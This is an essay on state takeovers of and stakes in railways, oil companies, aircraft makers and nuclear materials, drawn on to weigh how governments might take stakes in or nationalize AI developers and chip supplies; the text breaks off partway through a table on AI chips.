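American railroads tried to avoid a takeover. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, a board of five railroad executives began coordinating traffic voluntarily. But according to *Transportation*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the companies were struggling to raise money and find workers, and their employees were threatening to strike. Lawyers also doubted whether competing railroads could cooperate this closely without breaking antitrust law. With freight badly congested, President Wilson took over the railroads on 28 December.

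Wilson could act quickly because an army funding act of August 1916 already let the president take possession of transport systems in wartime. Congress settled the terms almost three months after the takeover, in the Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918).

The act promised each company a yearly payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. A railroad that had earned $10 million, $12 million and $14 million in those years could get up to $12 million a year. The government kept anything the railroad earned above that and covered any shortfall, starting with a $500 million fund. It also had to return the property in about the same condition. An owner who disliked the government's offer could go to a board of three referees and then to court, and could receive up to 90 percent of the estimated amount in the meantime.

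Prussia had used almost the same arrangement. In both countries the state ran the railway and paid its shareholders a fixed income. Prussian ministers intended this as a step towards state ownership, whereas Congress called its act "emergency legislation" and said it did not prejudge who should own the railroads in future. Congress also required federal control to end within 21 months of the formal conclusion of peace.

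William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for the government, proposed another five years of federal control (Financial History, 2024). Congress instead returned them to private control on 1 March 1920, but regulated them more tightly than before. According to *USRA and Utah Railroads*, railroads now needed federal permission to build or abandon lines, a new board handled wage disputes, and a company that earned more than 6 percent had to give up part of the excess to help weaker ones.

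The government held no stake in the companies before this takeover, so an earlier stake can't explain it. The causes were the war and a law that Congress had passed 16 months earlier. The Federal Control Act let the president use the fund to buy railroad shares and bonds after he had taken control, which reversed the usual order.

### Debt brings in the state

The French state owned railways long before 1937, having formed a state network out of ten small failing companies in 1878. It had also granted the owners of the private lines concessions of about a century, after which the lines would become state property. A French government that wanted to own every railway could therefore have waited for the concessions to expire.

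The private companies' losses in the 1930s made it harder for the French government to delay a takeover. SNCF's account of its origins dates its creation to an agreement that the private companies signed on 31 August 1937. The agreement merged them with the two state networks into a single company. The state held 51 percent and the old companies held the rest, so the government didn't have to buy them out completely at the start. SNCF began with 42,700 km of line and 515,000 workers, according to Science Museum Group's *Société Nationale des Chemins de Fer Français (SNCF)*, and became fully state-owned under a 1982 transport law.

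The important change in control came in 1937, when France took 51 percent of its railways. Full ownership followed 45 years later. The companies' debts seem to have mattered more than the state's earlier holdings. A state network had existed beside large private ones for almost sixty years, and that alone hadn't led governments to take over the rest. But when the companies ran short of money, France already had a state railway to merge them with.

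The US government created Conrail after Penn Central, which carried much of the freight in the American Northeast, went bankrupt in June 1970 and other railroads in the region also failed. Under laws passed in 1973 and 1976, the government bought most of the assets of Penn Central and six other bankrupt railroads and transferred them to Conrail, which it owned, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Giving Conrail a Green Light*. Conrail started running trains in April 1976. It was supposed to repay the government soon, but it lost so much money that it needed about $3.3 billion in aid in its early years.

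Conrail then recovered under government ownership. The Los Angeles Times' *Eager Investors Buy Conrail Stock, Drive Up Price* (1987) reports that it had been profitable since 1980, partly because of tax breaks, and had cut its workforce from 100,000 to 35,000. Employees received 15 percent of the shares in return for concessions on wages and work rules.

The government then had to decide how to sell Conrail. Thompson (1985), writing for Congress's research service, described two rival plans: selling it to the railroad company Norfolk Southern, or to investors who would later offer the shares to the public. The transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, favoured Norfolk Southern, which would have paid $1.2 billion. Many in Congress feared that this sale would lead to higher freight rates and layoffs. In 1986 Congress ordered a public offering instead, with the goal of raising at least $2 billion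 (U.S. Congress, 1986).

On 26 March 1987 the US government sold its 85 percent stake in Conrail for $1.65 billion. Cash from Conrail brought the total to $1.875 billion, according to Goldman Sachs, which managed the sale. That was a little below the goal and roughly a quarter of the more than $7 billion the government had put into rail service in the region.

The government still had influence over Conrail after the sale. For five years Conrail had to spend minimum amounts on its track and equipment, and it could not sell off a substantial part of its railway. For three years almost no shareholder could hold more than 10 percent of the votes. At Intel in 2025, by contrast, the government took shares and dropped most of its conditions on how the company spent its money.

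Conrail was a rescue, like those of 2008–09, and bankruptcy is enough to explain it. Of the four cases, then, only Prussia gives much support to the idea that earlier state ownership leads to more. A takeover happened in all four, so they can't show how often a state owned part of an industry and left the rest alone, although France did so for decades.

### What carries over to AI?

The Prussian complaint about duplication applies quite well to AI. Several developers train similar models at enormous expense, and a government that pooled their chips could attempt a larger training run than any developer could alone. Antitrust law could also push toward government control, as it did in 1917. If developers wanted to share compute or agree to slow down, their lawyers might warn them against it, and some developers might then prefer government control that made cooperation legal.

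The usual payment formulas would work badly for AI developers that lose money. Prussia's 1838 formula was based on dividends and the American one on past operating income. OpenAI pays no dividends and loses money, so both formulas would produce a payment of zero. Congress anticipated a similar problem in 1918 and let the president negotiate a different payment for any railroad whose "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the usual formula plainly unfair. A similar clause would cover every loss-making AI developer, but the payment would depend on negotiating over future profits that nobody can predict.

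Governments could also take over railways slowly. Almost six years passed between Penn Central's bankruptcy and Conrail's first train, and the tracks were still useful. If an AI developer spent six years in bankruptcy, its models would be worthless and its researchers would have left. Prussia's gradual purchases would also be too slow for AI, unless AGI is much further away than most developers expect. Of the four takeovers, only the American one of 1917 happened fast enough to be a plausible model for AI.

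Running a railway also depended less on invention than developing AI does. Conrail's managers improved it largely by doing familiar work with fewer people. A government that took over an AI developer would need the developer to keep inventing, or the model the government had acquired would soon fall behind. Prussian ministers thought that progress came from ambitious individuals within an organization at least as much as from competition between companies. It is unclear whether that is true of AI research, and it can't be determined from the history of railways.

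The biggest difference between railways and AI models is that a model can be copied. Prussian ministers argued that a railway needed a single operator, because attempts to let several companies run trains on the same line had mostly failed. A government and a developer can each run the same model on their own machines without interfering with each other. A state that only wants to use a model therefore has less reason to take over the company that made it. It would need control mainly to decide what to train next, or to stop anyone else from using the model.

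Data centres are more like railways. They are expensive, fixed in place and of little use to two operators at once, and a government could rent them in a war on terms like those of 1918. It could also return them afterwards, although chips age much faster than rails. Returning a developer to its shareholders would mean less than returning a railroad, because the government could keep a copy of the weights.

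## What happened to partial state stakes in oil companies?

Britain bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1914, sold its last large block of shares in 1987, and mostly left the company to its managers in between. Saudi Arabia bought a quarter of Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil, in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980. Britain started with the larger stake but intervened much less, so the size of a government's first purchase is a poor guide to what it does later.

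### Britain buys fuel for its navy

Before the First World War, the Royal Navy was converting its ships from coal to oil, which Britain hardly produced. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company had found oil in Persia, now Iran, but needed money. Under an agreement of 20 May 1914, the British government invested £2.2 million in the company, with £2,000,000 going to ordinary shares, £1,000 to preference shares and £199,000 to debentures, a form of loan (The Spectator, 1914). The House of Commons supported the purchase by 254 votes to 18 (New Zealand Herald, 1914). Most accounts put the government's stake at 51 percent of the shares, although Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* gives 53 percent.

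The government also appointed two directors who could veto any board decision, and it signed a long contract for naval fuel at a secret price. *Oil for British Navy*, a 1914 newspaper report, quotes The Times as expecting that the Admiralty could also bargain harder with other oil companies once it had its own supply. The Pentagon had a similar advantage in 2026, when it told Anthropic that it had many other vendors.

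A veto over everything would have worried private shareholders, so the Treasury wrote to the company promising to keep interference in ordinary business to "the minimum necessary". It also promised to consider the company's financial interests, in which the government now had a large stake. Hansard (1929), the record of parliamentary debates, reproduces the letter. The Treasury refused to make these promises binding, but later governments largely kept them.

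The state's holding grew but brought little more control. Parliament authorized a further purchase in 1919. In 1975 the Bank of England took over another fifth of the company, by then called British Petroleum, when it rescued Burmah Oil, a BP shareholder. The government began selling in 1977, and its final sale coincided with the stock market crash of October 1987.

A deal like this with an AI developer would nearly meet both IAPS conditions on paper. As majority shareholder, the government could elect a board that would start a training run, its directors could veto one, and a supply contract could require the developer to deliver the finished weights. But if officials behaved as the British Treasury did, the developer's managers would still make nearly all the decisions.

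### Saudi Arabia buys Aramco in stages

Saudi Arabia was taking half of Aramco's profits before it owned any shares. Time reported that the company agreed to an equal split in 1950, when it earned $180 million before royalties. Demand then soared. Every year Aramco's American owners told it how much oil they wanted, and the 1969 requests were so high that an executive called them all back to check, according to Saudi Aramco's company history, *Energy to the World*.

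The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, proposed that oil-producing states buy into the companies gradually, an alternative to nationalization that he called "participation." In 1972 he asked for half of Aramco and the Americans offered 20 percent. They settled on 25 percent at first and 51 percent later, Arab News reports. According to the magazine Resources, the general agreement for the Gulf states scheduled gradual increases to 51 percent by 1983 and based compensation on book value. Book value is roughly what a company has spent on its wells and equipment, minus wear, and doesn't include the value of the oil still in the ground.

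Saudi Arabia paid more than $500 million for its 25 percent stake in Aramco, according to Time's *Shadow over Aramco*. After the sale, Exxon, Texaco and Standard Oil of California (SoCal) each held 22.5 percent, and Mobil held 7.5 percent.

The price soon looked very low. Time estimated Aramco's profit at more than 50 cents a barrel on 7.3 million barrels a day, or about $1.3 billion a year. At that rate, a quarter of the profits would repay the purchase price in about 18 months. But the Saudi government was already collecting $7 a barrel in royalties and taxes, around 14 times the company's profit. Raising taxes by 50 cents a barrel would have brought in about as much as owning the whole company, so income alone doesn't explain why the government went on buying.

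The Saudi government also did not need a majority stake to give Aramco orders. When war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in October 1973, Saudi Arabia told Aramco to cut production and stop shipping oil to the United States. Aramco obeyed, although American companies still owned three quarters of it. The Saudi state controlled the territory, the oil and the ports, and the owners could have lost everything they had there if Aramco had refused.

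The war also wrecked the 1972 schedule. Oil prices roughly quadrupled, and the Saudis raised their share of the company to 60 percent in 1974, then negotiated for the rest. Saudi Aramco's timeline, *1980s*, records that the government completed the purchase in 1980, with financial effect backdated to 1976. The final settlement also used book value. The American companies kept working in the kingdom for a fee and remained important customers. They were still negotiating over the price of Saudi oil in early 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aramco agreed to buy Saudi crude at fixed prices* (1987).

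Saudi Arabia's purchase of Aramco is the clearest example of a stepwise buyout in the industries discussed so far. A minority stake was offered as a substitute for nationalization, but it stopped serving that purpose within two years. It's less clear that the first 25 percent caused the later purchases. Iraq nationalized its main foreign oil company in 1972 without waiting for a schedule, and Libya and Algeria also seized foreign holdings in the early 1970s. Saudi Arabia would probably have owned Aramco by the 1980s even without that first stake.

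The stake may have made the takeover smoother, since both sides had already agreed on a valuation method and the Americans had a reason to stay. If so, it removed some of the problems that might have discouraged a sudden seizure.

### Mexico, Iran and Norway

Mexico seized its foreign-owned oil companies in March 1938, after they refused to comply with a court ruling on wages. Iran nationalized the local business of Anglo-Persian, by then called Anglo-Iranian, in 1951. Neither government held a controlling stake beforehand. In both cases, foreign buyers responded with embargoes (Mahdavi 2014, *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*), and production fell sharply.

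Mahdavi argues that a government is more likely to nationalize when it thinks the division of profits is unfair, and compares Iran with Saudi Arabia. From 1930 to 1950, Britain consistently took more of the profit from Iranian oil than Iran did, while Saudi Arabia and the American side received nearly equal amounts. Iran nationalized within months of Aramco's equal split with Saudi Arabia. Two countries are a small sample, but the argument resembles Trump's claim that people will like AI better if they share in its success.

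Britain's majority stake did not protect the company from Iran. It may have made compromise harder, because a dispute over royalties was also a dispute with the British government. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. The next year a group of foreign companies began running the main oil fields and deciding how much to produce, while Iran kept formal ownership of its oil industry.

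Norway shows that a majority stake can last for decades without leading to further nationalization. It founded Statoil, now Equinor, as a wholly state-owned company in 1972 and sold part of it in 2001. The state's share then moved in both directions, according to Equinor's *Our shareholders*:

| Date | State's share | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | 81.7 percent | Stock market listing |
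| 2005 | 70.9 percent | Two further share sales |
| October 2007 | 62.5 percent | Merger with Hydro's oil and gas business |
| March 2009 | 67 percent | Purchases in the market |
| September 2026 | 67 percent | None |

Parliament decided in 2001 that the state should keep at least two thirds of the company. The merger took the state's stake below that level, and the increase in 2008–09 restored it rather than moving towards full ownership. Equinor has only one class of shares, so the state has no extra votes. According to *What the State owns*, by Norway's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, the government's declared aim is the highest possible return over time.

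That ministry took over the shares from the oil ministry, whose regulatory work affected Equinor. EnergyWatch's *Norwegian state relegates Equinor ownership* reported that critics had complained of a conflict of interest. The transfer partly answers DeHaven's objection that a government can't regulate an industry neutrally while owning shares in it. The state can put ownership and regulation in separate offices, though both still answer to the same cabinet.

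Norway also has less need than most owners to direct Equinor through its shares, because it taxes and licenses oil production and directly owns about 30 percent of the country's oil and gas reserves. A separate state company, Petoro, manages those holdings.

### Why oil companies lost their bargaining power

The economist Raymond Vernon offered a general explanation, the "obsolescing bargain", in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). According to the summary in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004), the first deal favours the foreign investor, but once the investor has built something in the country, its assets become hostages and power shifts to the host state.

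Suppose an oil company is thinking of spending $1 billion on a new field. The field would sell $300 million of oil a year and cost $50 million a year to run. The company could earn $150 million a year by investing the money elsewhere, so it will develop the field only if the government takes at most $100 million a year.

Once the company has drilled the wells, it can't take them away. If they have no resale value, it will keep operating as long as its share of the revenue exceeds the $50 million running cost, so the government can now demand almost $250 million a year. The field hasn't changed and the government hasn't bought any shares, but it has gained power because the company has already spent the money.

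Governments don't always demand that much, because companies stop investing when they expect to lose their investments. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* describes research by Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez on fields where the major oil companies began production between 1974 and 1999. In countries with few limits on the government, the companies delayed investment, production and tax payments, so the government always had more to gain by waiting than by seizing what was already there.

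### When do governments seize oil companies?

If a government can raise taxes, it isn't obvious why it would take over a company it runs less well. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, built a model to explain this. In simplified form, a government seizes the company when

p × Q + S − C > T + V

Here p is today's oil price and Q is the oil about to be sold, so p × Q is what the state gains immediately by seizing the company. S is what the state expects to earn later by running the business itself, and C is the cost of the seizure, including lawsuits and sanctions. On the other side, T is this year's tax and V is the value of future taxes if the company stays.

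When the oil price spikes, the government immediately has more to gain from seizing a company, but the tax it can collect doesn't rise by as much. A company will pay tax only as long as its future in the country is worth more than the tax bill, and a temporary spike doesn't make that future more valuable. The two sides could agree in advance on taxes that rise with the price, but, as Guriev and his co-authors explained on VoxEU, the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. Strong courts and parliaments make seizure less attractive by increasing what the government would lose from it.

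They tested this with data on expropriations of foreign-owned oil companies. An earlier version of the study, published in Russian in 2008, covers 98 cases in 40 countries between 1955 and 2003. It counts seizures by law, seizures outside the law, forced sales, and contract changes that transferred ownership. For every country and year, they recorded whether at least one expropriation had happened. They then used logistic regression to estimate how different factors change the odds of expropriation.

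The paper's measure of an oil shock is the gap between the actual price and the price predicted from earlier prices and the long-run trend. The estimated coefficient is about 1.8, so when the price is twice the predicted level, the odds of an expropriation are about 3.5 times as high as when it matches the prediction. In an average year, the chance of an expropriation in any one country was about 1.8 percent, and a shock of that size would raise it to roughly 6 percent.

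Political institutions also mattered. On a seven-point index of how far other institutions constrain a country's leader, each extra point lowered the odds of a seizure by about 16 to 22 percent in the main estimates. This result is less secure than the one for prices. It nearly disappears in one comparison across countries that accounts for literacy, although it holds up better in comparisons of each country with itself over time. The paper also acknowledges that the 1973 war could have caused both the high prices and some of the seizures.

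Mahdavi studied 62 producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and defined nationalization differently, as the creation of a majority state-owned oil company. A very large oil price shock raised the estimated yearly chance of nationalization from about 1 percent to 4 percent. Moving from full autocracy to full democracy lowered it from 3 percent to below 1 percent.

Mahdavi also found that a country was more likely to nationalize in the year after others had done so, perhaps because the first governments had already tested how foreign powers would respond. The effect remains after accounting for shocks to the world oil price, which Guriev and his colleagues thought could explain waves of nationalization. If the same is true of AI, one government's seizure of a developer could make other governments more likely to seize one, even if they own no shares.

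Neither study tests whether a minority stake leads to a takeover. Guriev and his co-authors count Saudi Arabia's 25 percent purchase as an expropriation, so in their data the stake is itself an outcome to explain. Governments that expropriated once often expropriated again. Of the 40 countries on their list, 21 appear more than once, and these account for 77 of the 96 events. Kuwait appears six times in the 1970s alone. This pattern is consistent with stakes leading to takeovers, but it doesn't show that they do, because some repeat events involved different companies and high prices pushed the same governments towards each purchase.

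### Do AI developers fit the obsolescing bargain?

An AI developer's main assets differ in how easily a government could hold them hostage.

| Asset | Can the owner move it? | How long does it keep its value? | Can the state use it without the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field | No | Decades | Yes, with enough engineers |
| Data centre | The chips, slowly; the building and power supply, no | Years, until better chips replace the old ones | Yes, with power and technicians |
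| Model weights | Yes, as a copy | Months at the frontier | Yes, with suitable machines |
| Researchers | They can leave | As long as they keep up with the field | No |

Data centres fit Vernon's argument best, but AI companies often rent them from other companies. A government that threatened a data centre rented by OpenAI or Anthropic would also threaten its owner, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. These owners have their own reasons to resist, and they could build their next data centre in another country.

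Before a training run, an AI developer can refuse to spend the money or choose where to spend it. Afterwards, a government that gets a copy of the weights can use them, which puts the developer in much the same position as an oil company that has just drilled its wells. But a frontier model may be out of date within a year, and the government then needs the developer's cooperation again. The government's bargaining power would rise after each training run and fall as the model aged, whereas an oil state's power usually lasted because the oil was still there.

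AGI could change this because, as jhallard argues, automated research would reduce the staff's leverage. In Guriev's model, S would rise because the state could run the project well on its own, and the future value of leaving the company private might not rise as fast. A government that expected this might also prefer to act before the developer finished the AI model, while the government could still control who received the first copy.

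Ownership, however, is a reason to think OpenAI and Anthropic would be harder to nationalize than the oil companies were. Guriev's data cover only foreign-owned companies, so they can't show how often governments seize domestic ones. But foreign ownership clearly mattered in Mexico, Iran and the Gulf. Leaders could present a takeover as recovering the nation's property from outsiders, and the companies' shareholders had no vote there. OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors include many Americans with lawyers, lobbyists and access to Congress.

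The American experience in the 1970s is probably more relevant to chipmakers and AI companies than the Saudi one. In Mahdavi's model, the chance of a US oil nationalization peaked at 10 percent in 1974, but the United States never nationalized its oil industry. It controlled prices instead, and in 1980 it introduced a windfall tax on domestic oil. Those measures took some of the extra money from high prices but left the companies in private hands.

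An American AI developer operating abroad looks more like an oil company because it depends on a foreign host, as OpenAI would at G42's campus in Abu Dhabi. But a host that tried to seize a developer's models could lose its next shipment of American chips, much as Iran lost customers for its oil after nationalizing the industry in 1951.

The most worrying part of the Saudi case for a 5 percent stake in American AI developers is how quickly the 1972 agreement failed. The two sides had negotiated a schedule of about ten years, but a jump in the value of oil made it obsolete in one year. A model that could automate most research would raise an AI developer's value even more suddenly. The government might then no longer have its original reasons for accepting a 5 percent limit, so the limit would depend on the courts and Congress.

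## What do aircraft makers and nuclear technology show?

Aircraft makers resemble AI developers more closely than railways or oil companies do. They depend on engineers to design the next product, and governments want that product for their armed forces. France, Britain and the United States all intervened in their aircraft industries in the twentieth century. None of the three governments had a significant shareholding in the companies beforehand, and their holdings afterward ranged from full ownership to no shares.

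| Case | Trigger | What the state took | Money | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French aircraft makers, 1936–37 | Rearmament and a new left-wing government | About two thirds of six new companies | Compensation to the old owners | None before the Second World War |
| Rolls-Royce, 1971 | Ruinous losses on one engine | All of a new company that bought the engine business | £508 million in shares by 1982 | Sale in 1987 |
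| Lockheed, 1971 | Shortage of cash | No shares | Guarantees for up to $250 million of loans | Guarantee ended in 1977 |
| British Aerospace, 1977 | An election promise | All of the company | Compensation to the old owners | Sales in 1981 and 1985 |

France's left-wing Popular Front won the 1936 election while neighbouring Germany was rearming, and it wanted to stop companies from profiting from weapons. A law of August 1936 let the government expropriate arms factories. The air minister, Pierre Cot, used it to group most airframe makers into six regional companies, but engine makers stayed mostly private. Cot needed the old owners' skills, so he put several of them in charge of their former factories. One of them, Marcel Bloch, ran the south-western company and kept his own private design firm.

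Before nationalization, the French state was almost the aircraft industry's only customer. Ministers had used orders and subsidies to push small manufacturers to merge, with little success. This is evidence against the idea that a government with strong buying power won't need to nationalize. State ownership alone didn't produce aircraft quickly. French factories delivered only a few dozen military planes a month in early 1938, and output rose steeply only after the government placed large orders and paid for new machinery.

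### One engine, two rescues

In 1968 Rolls-Royce agreed to supply a new engine, the RB211, for Lockheed's TriStar airliner. The aviation minister, Frederick Corfield, told Parliament that by February 1971 each engine was going to cost £110,000 more than Lockheed had agreed to pay (Hansard, 1971). Rolls-Royce expected its losses on the project to exceed its net tangible assets, and its board asked for a receiver to take charge of the company on behalf of its creditors.

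The British government had already put £47 million into the engine, according to Hansard (1971), but it owned no shares in Rolls-Royce. It then set up a wholly state-owned company to buy the parts of the business that mattered for defence and for airlines already flying Rolls-Royce engines. It left other divisions, such as diesel engines, for the receiver to sell.

The government bought these assets from the receiver, not Rolls-Royce itself. Corfield explained that nationalizing the company earlier would have exposed the state to unlimited penalties under the Lockheed contract. By waiting for the receiver, the government could acquire the factories and patents without the contract, then negotiate a new one. A government rescuing an AI developer might do the same, because it would want the model weights and staff but perhaps not the developer's commitments to buy huge amounts of compute. An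 earlier stake would help little in such a rescue, since a receiver pays shareholders last.

The state was now the company's only shareholder, but it promised to stay out of daily business. Tony Benn, the industry secretary, set out the terms in a 1974 memorandum (Hansard, 1974). The board was to behave as far as possible like that of a private company and earn a commercial return. It needed the government's agreement to enter new kinds of business or sell a significant part of the company, and it had to consult ministers before appointing directors. The government described itself as "sole shareholder, banker, and principal customer". As customer and banker, it expected to discuss which engines the company would develop and how to pay for them, so it could influence the most important technical choices without using its shareholder votes.

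By March 1985 the government had spent £604 million on engine programmes, on top of the £508 million it paid for shares (Hansard, 1986). The company had repaid its loans. The 1987 sale raised £1,363 million before costs and other deductions (Hansard, 1990), of which the government received £1,028 million, according to a later parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1990). Consumer prices had risen about fivefold since 1971, so the state got back much less in real terms than it had put in. But it did get a working engine company, which was the purpose of the rescue.

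In the United States, the RB211's troubles nearly put Lockheed out of business, after it had lost $86.3 million in 1970 and settled expensive disputes with the Pentagon. According to GAO's *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984), a review of the rescues of the 1970s, Lockheed couldn't sell the TriStar without the engines, and Britain would not guarantee their production unless it knew that the TriStar would go ahead. In August 1971, Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed. The House passed the bill by 192 votes to 189, according to Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle*.

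The *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (U.S. Congress, 1971) made no provision for the government to take shares. It nevertheless gave a board of three senior officials considerable power over the borrower:

- While Lockheed owed money on the guaranteed loans, it could not pay dividends on its common stock unless the board agreed.
- The board could inspect Lockheed's books and block sales of assets that might affect repayment.
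- If bad management was the reason nobody would lend to a company, the board had to require changes in management before guaranteeing a loan.

Lockheed's guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in September 1974. The company and its banks ended the arrangement in October 1977, and the government made about $30.5 million from fees and interest after expenses, according to *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats, 1978).

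The same engine therefore led Britain to own Rolls-Royce for sixteen years, while the United States took no stake in Lockheed. The companies' finances explain much of the difference. Officials thought Lockheed was temporarily short of cash, whereas Rolls-Royce's losses were likely to exceed its assets. If the comparison holds for AI, a developer that can't borrow for its next training run might get a loan guarantee, and one whose debts exceed its assets would be more likely to be nationalized.

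The Lockheed guarantee made later rescues easier. GAO judged that it removed a "fundamental roadblock" for supporters of aid to New York City and Chrysler. In the Chrysler case, the government also took warrants. A rescue in which the government takes no shares can therefore set a precedent for later part-ownership. However, GAO thought that in future rescues officials should be able to reject a company's plan but not write one, because the government could then be responsible for the outcome.

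### How British Aerospace ended up with a golden share

The Labour government created British Aerospace in 1977 by nationalizing the country's main aircraft and missile makers. Labour had promised this in its election campaigns, and the takeover did not depend on any company failing. Owners received government stock based on what their shares were worth, or would have been worth if listed, during a period that ended more than three years before the takeover. The formula did not adjust for later inflation. The owners of the British Aircraft Corporation claimed £350 million and got £95 million, according to a speaker in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1986).

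Former owners challenged the formula in court, but in the *Case of Lithgow and Others v. the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 1986), the judges found no violation of their rights. American shareholders could probably expect better treatment under the Fifth Amendment. The valuation date would matter a great deal for an AI developer. OpenAI's reported value rose by more than 60 percent between March and September 2026, so using the March value instead of the September value would have cut the owners' compensation by almost 40 percent.

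Margaret Thatcher's government sold about half of British Aerospace in 1981. It promised to keep at least 25 percent of the shares so that it could block changes to the rules on foreign ownership and directors' nationality in the company's articles of association. Changing a British company's articles takes three quarters of the votes cast, so a shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can always block a change.

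In January 1985 ministers announced that they would sell the remaining 48.43 percent and rely on a single "special share", now usually called a golden share (Hansard, 1985). The government could use it to nominate a director, stop foreigners from owning more than 15 percent of the company, and keep the directors British. When the sale went ahead that May, the opposition accused ministers of breaking their promise. The minister, Geoffrey Pattie, answered that the special share protected the ownership and nationality rules just as effectively (Hansard, 1985). The government received £363 million for its shares and kept its veto.

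Lord Diamond, an opposition peer, made the better objection that with 48 percent of the votes the government could block a change to any of the company's articles, while the special share protected only two. A golden share works well when the government knows in advance which decisions it cares about. In 1985 foreign ownership was an obvious choice. With a golden share in an AI developer, the government would have to choose those decisions for a technology that changes every few months, and a veto over selling the company abroad wouldn't help if officials later wanted to stop a training run. Ordinary voting shares give the government influence over decisions it didn't foresee, but only those that come to a vote.

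Hansard's *Golden Shares* (1987) lists twelve privatized companies in which the British government held a golden share, including British Gas, British Telecom and Rolls-Royce. Some of these shares had end dates. Jaguar's protected the newly privatized company from a takeover by barring anyone from holding more than 15 percent of it, and was due to lapse at the end of 1990 (Hansard, 1986). The government gave up the share a year early, in 1989, and Ford bought the company.

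Ministers also loosened the restrictions on defence companies over time. In 2002 they let Rolls-Royce drop a 49.5 percent limit on total foreign ownership (Rolls-Royce, *Foreign Shareholding Limit*, 2002) and relaxed the rules for British Aerospace's successor, BAE Systems. Both companies had complained that the limit put off American investors, Gill reported in Flight International. Foreigners now own about 65 percent of BAE's shares, but according to BAE Systems' *Individual foreign shareholding restrictions*, no single foreign holder can have more than 15 percent of the votes without a change to this limit, which the government must approve.

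In Britain, golden shares mostly helped the state give up ownership. The government has never used its special shares to take back Rolls-Royce or BAE. The U.S. government, by contrast, acquired its golden share in U.S. Steel, a company it had never owned. The British cases don't show whether that kind of share leads to further intervention, but they suggest that a government can hold a veto for decades without seeking to own the rest of the company.

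### Who could build a reactor?

Nuclear technology is the clearest case of an input monopoly, because the US government owned the material but did not take over the companies. After the Second World War, Congress moved the atomic programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the Commission ownership of all "fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. These materials can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb or a reactor.

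The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) controlled the material at each stage:

1. A company could mine uranium, but it needed a licence to transfer more than a trivial amount to anyone else.
2. It could not own a plant that produced fissionable material, unless the plant was useful for research and too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.
3. If it lawfully made some material in privately funded research, the material belonged to the Commission, which had to pay just compensation.
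4. It could apply to use the Commission's material for research, medicine or a licensed purpose, but never in quantities sufficient for a weapon. The Commission had to take the material back from anyone who broke the safety rules or used it for something else.

In 1950, an electricity company might have had the money and engineers to build a reactor, but it could not have fuelled one without the Commission's agreement. It also could not have kept the plutonium the reactor made. The government could therefore decide who built what without owning a share in General Electric or Westinghouse.

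The Commission could hire contractors to run its plants. They had to report on their work, submit to frequent inspections, follow its security rules and get permission to subcontract. The president decided at least once a year how much material to produce. General Electric ran the Hanford reactors in Washington State on these terms, and the government owned the plutonium. An AI project that worked this way would pass both parts of the IAPS test.

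But the monopoly did not cause the American bomb project. The army had built the plants during the war, and the government already owned nearly all the material when Congress passed the 1946 Act. Congress mainly stopped a private industry from starting, so it had few owners to compensate. A similar law for AI chips would take property from some of the largest companies in the world.

The government's nuclear monopoly weakened as civilian demand grew. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a nuclear plant because it expected the plant to produce cheaper electricity than coal. In August 1964 President Johnson signed a law that allowed private ownership of the fuel. He said that mandatory government ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry"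 (Johnson 1964, *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*).

The government gave up compulsory ownership of nuclear fuel gradually, and it kept control over who could have the fuel and over enrichment, the hardest step in making it. Under *Public Law 88-489* (U.S. Congress, 1964), power companies could lease fuel from the Commission until June 1973 at the latest, and then had to own it. From 1969 they could also bring their own uranium to the Commission's plants and pay for enrichment. The Commission could still refuse a licence to anyone whose possession of the material would harm national security or pose an unreasonable danger to the public. The government also remained the country's only commercial enricher until it sold that business in 1998.

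### Hiring companies instead of buying them

The Manhattan Project used contractors from the start. DuPont built Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, relied on contractors even more, and NASA spent most of its budget outside its own centres. North American Aviation built the crew capsule and Grumman built the lander. The government did not buy any of these companies.

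According to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), each project cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, or roughly $80 billion in the 2020 economy. The $435 billion needed to buy the cheapest majority stake in OpenAI would pay for more than five years of a Manhattan-sized effort. Amazon alone invested more than $80 billion in 2025, although Levin and Maas thought an AGI project on that scale would be beyond private companies. A government project would have to spend much more than its predecessors to stand out from private efforts, or use machines that companies had already built.

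American officials who have called for a national AGI project have also proposed using contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission suggested multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and did not ask the government to buy the companies. If the government followed its usual practice, it would control the work through those contracts and not through shares in Intel or OpenAI.

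### Could a government own enough chips?

Chips are the nearest thing in AI to fissile material, but a government would find a monopoly over them much harder to create.

| | Fissile material in 1946 | AI chips in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | The US government, through its contractors | TSMC makes nearly all leading chips, and several companies design them |
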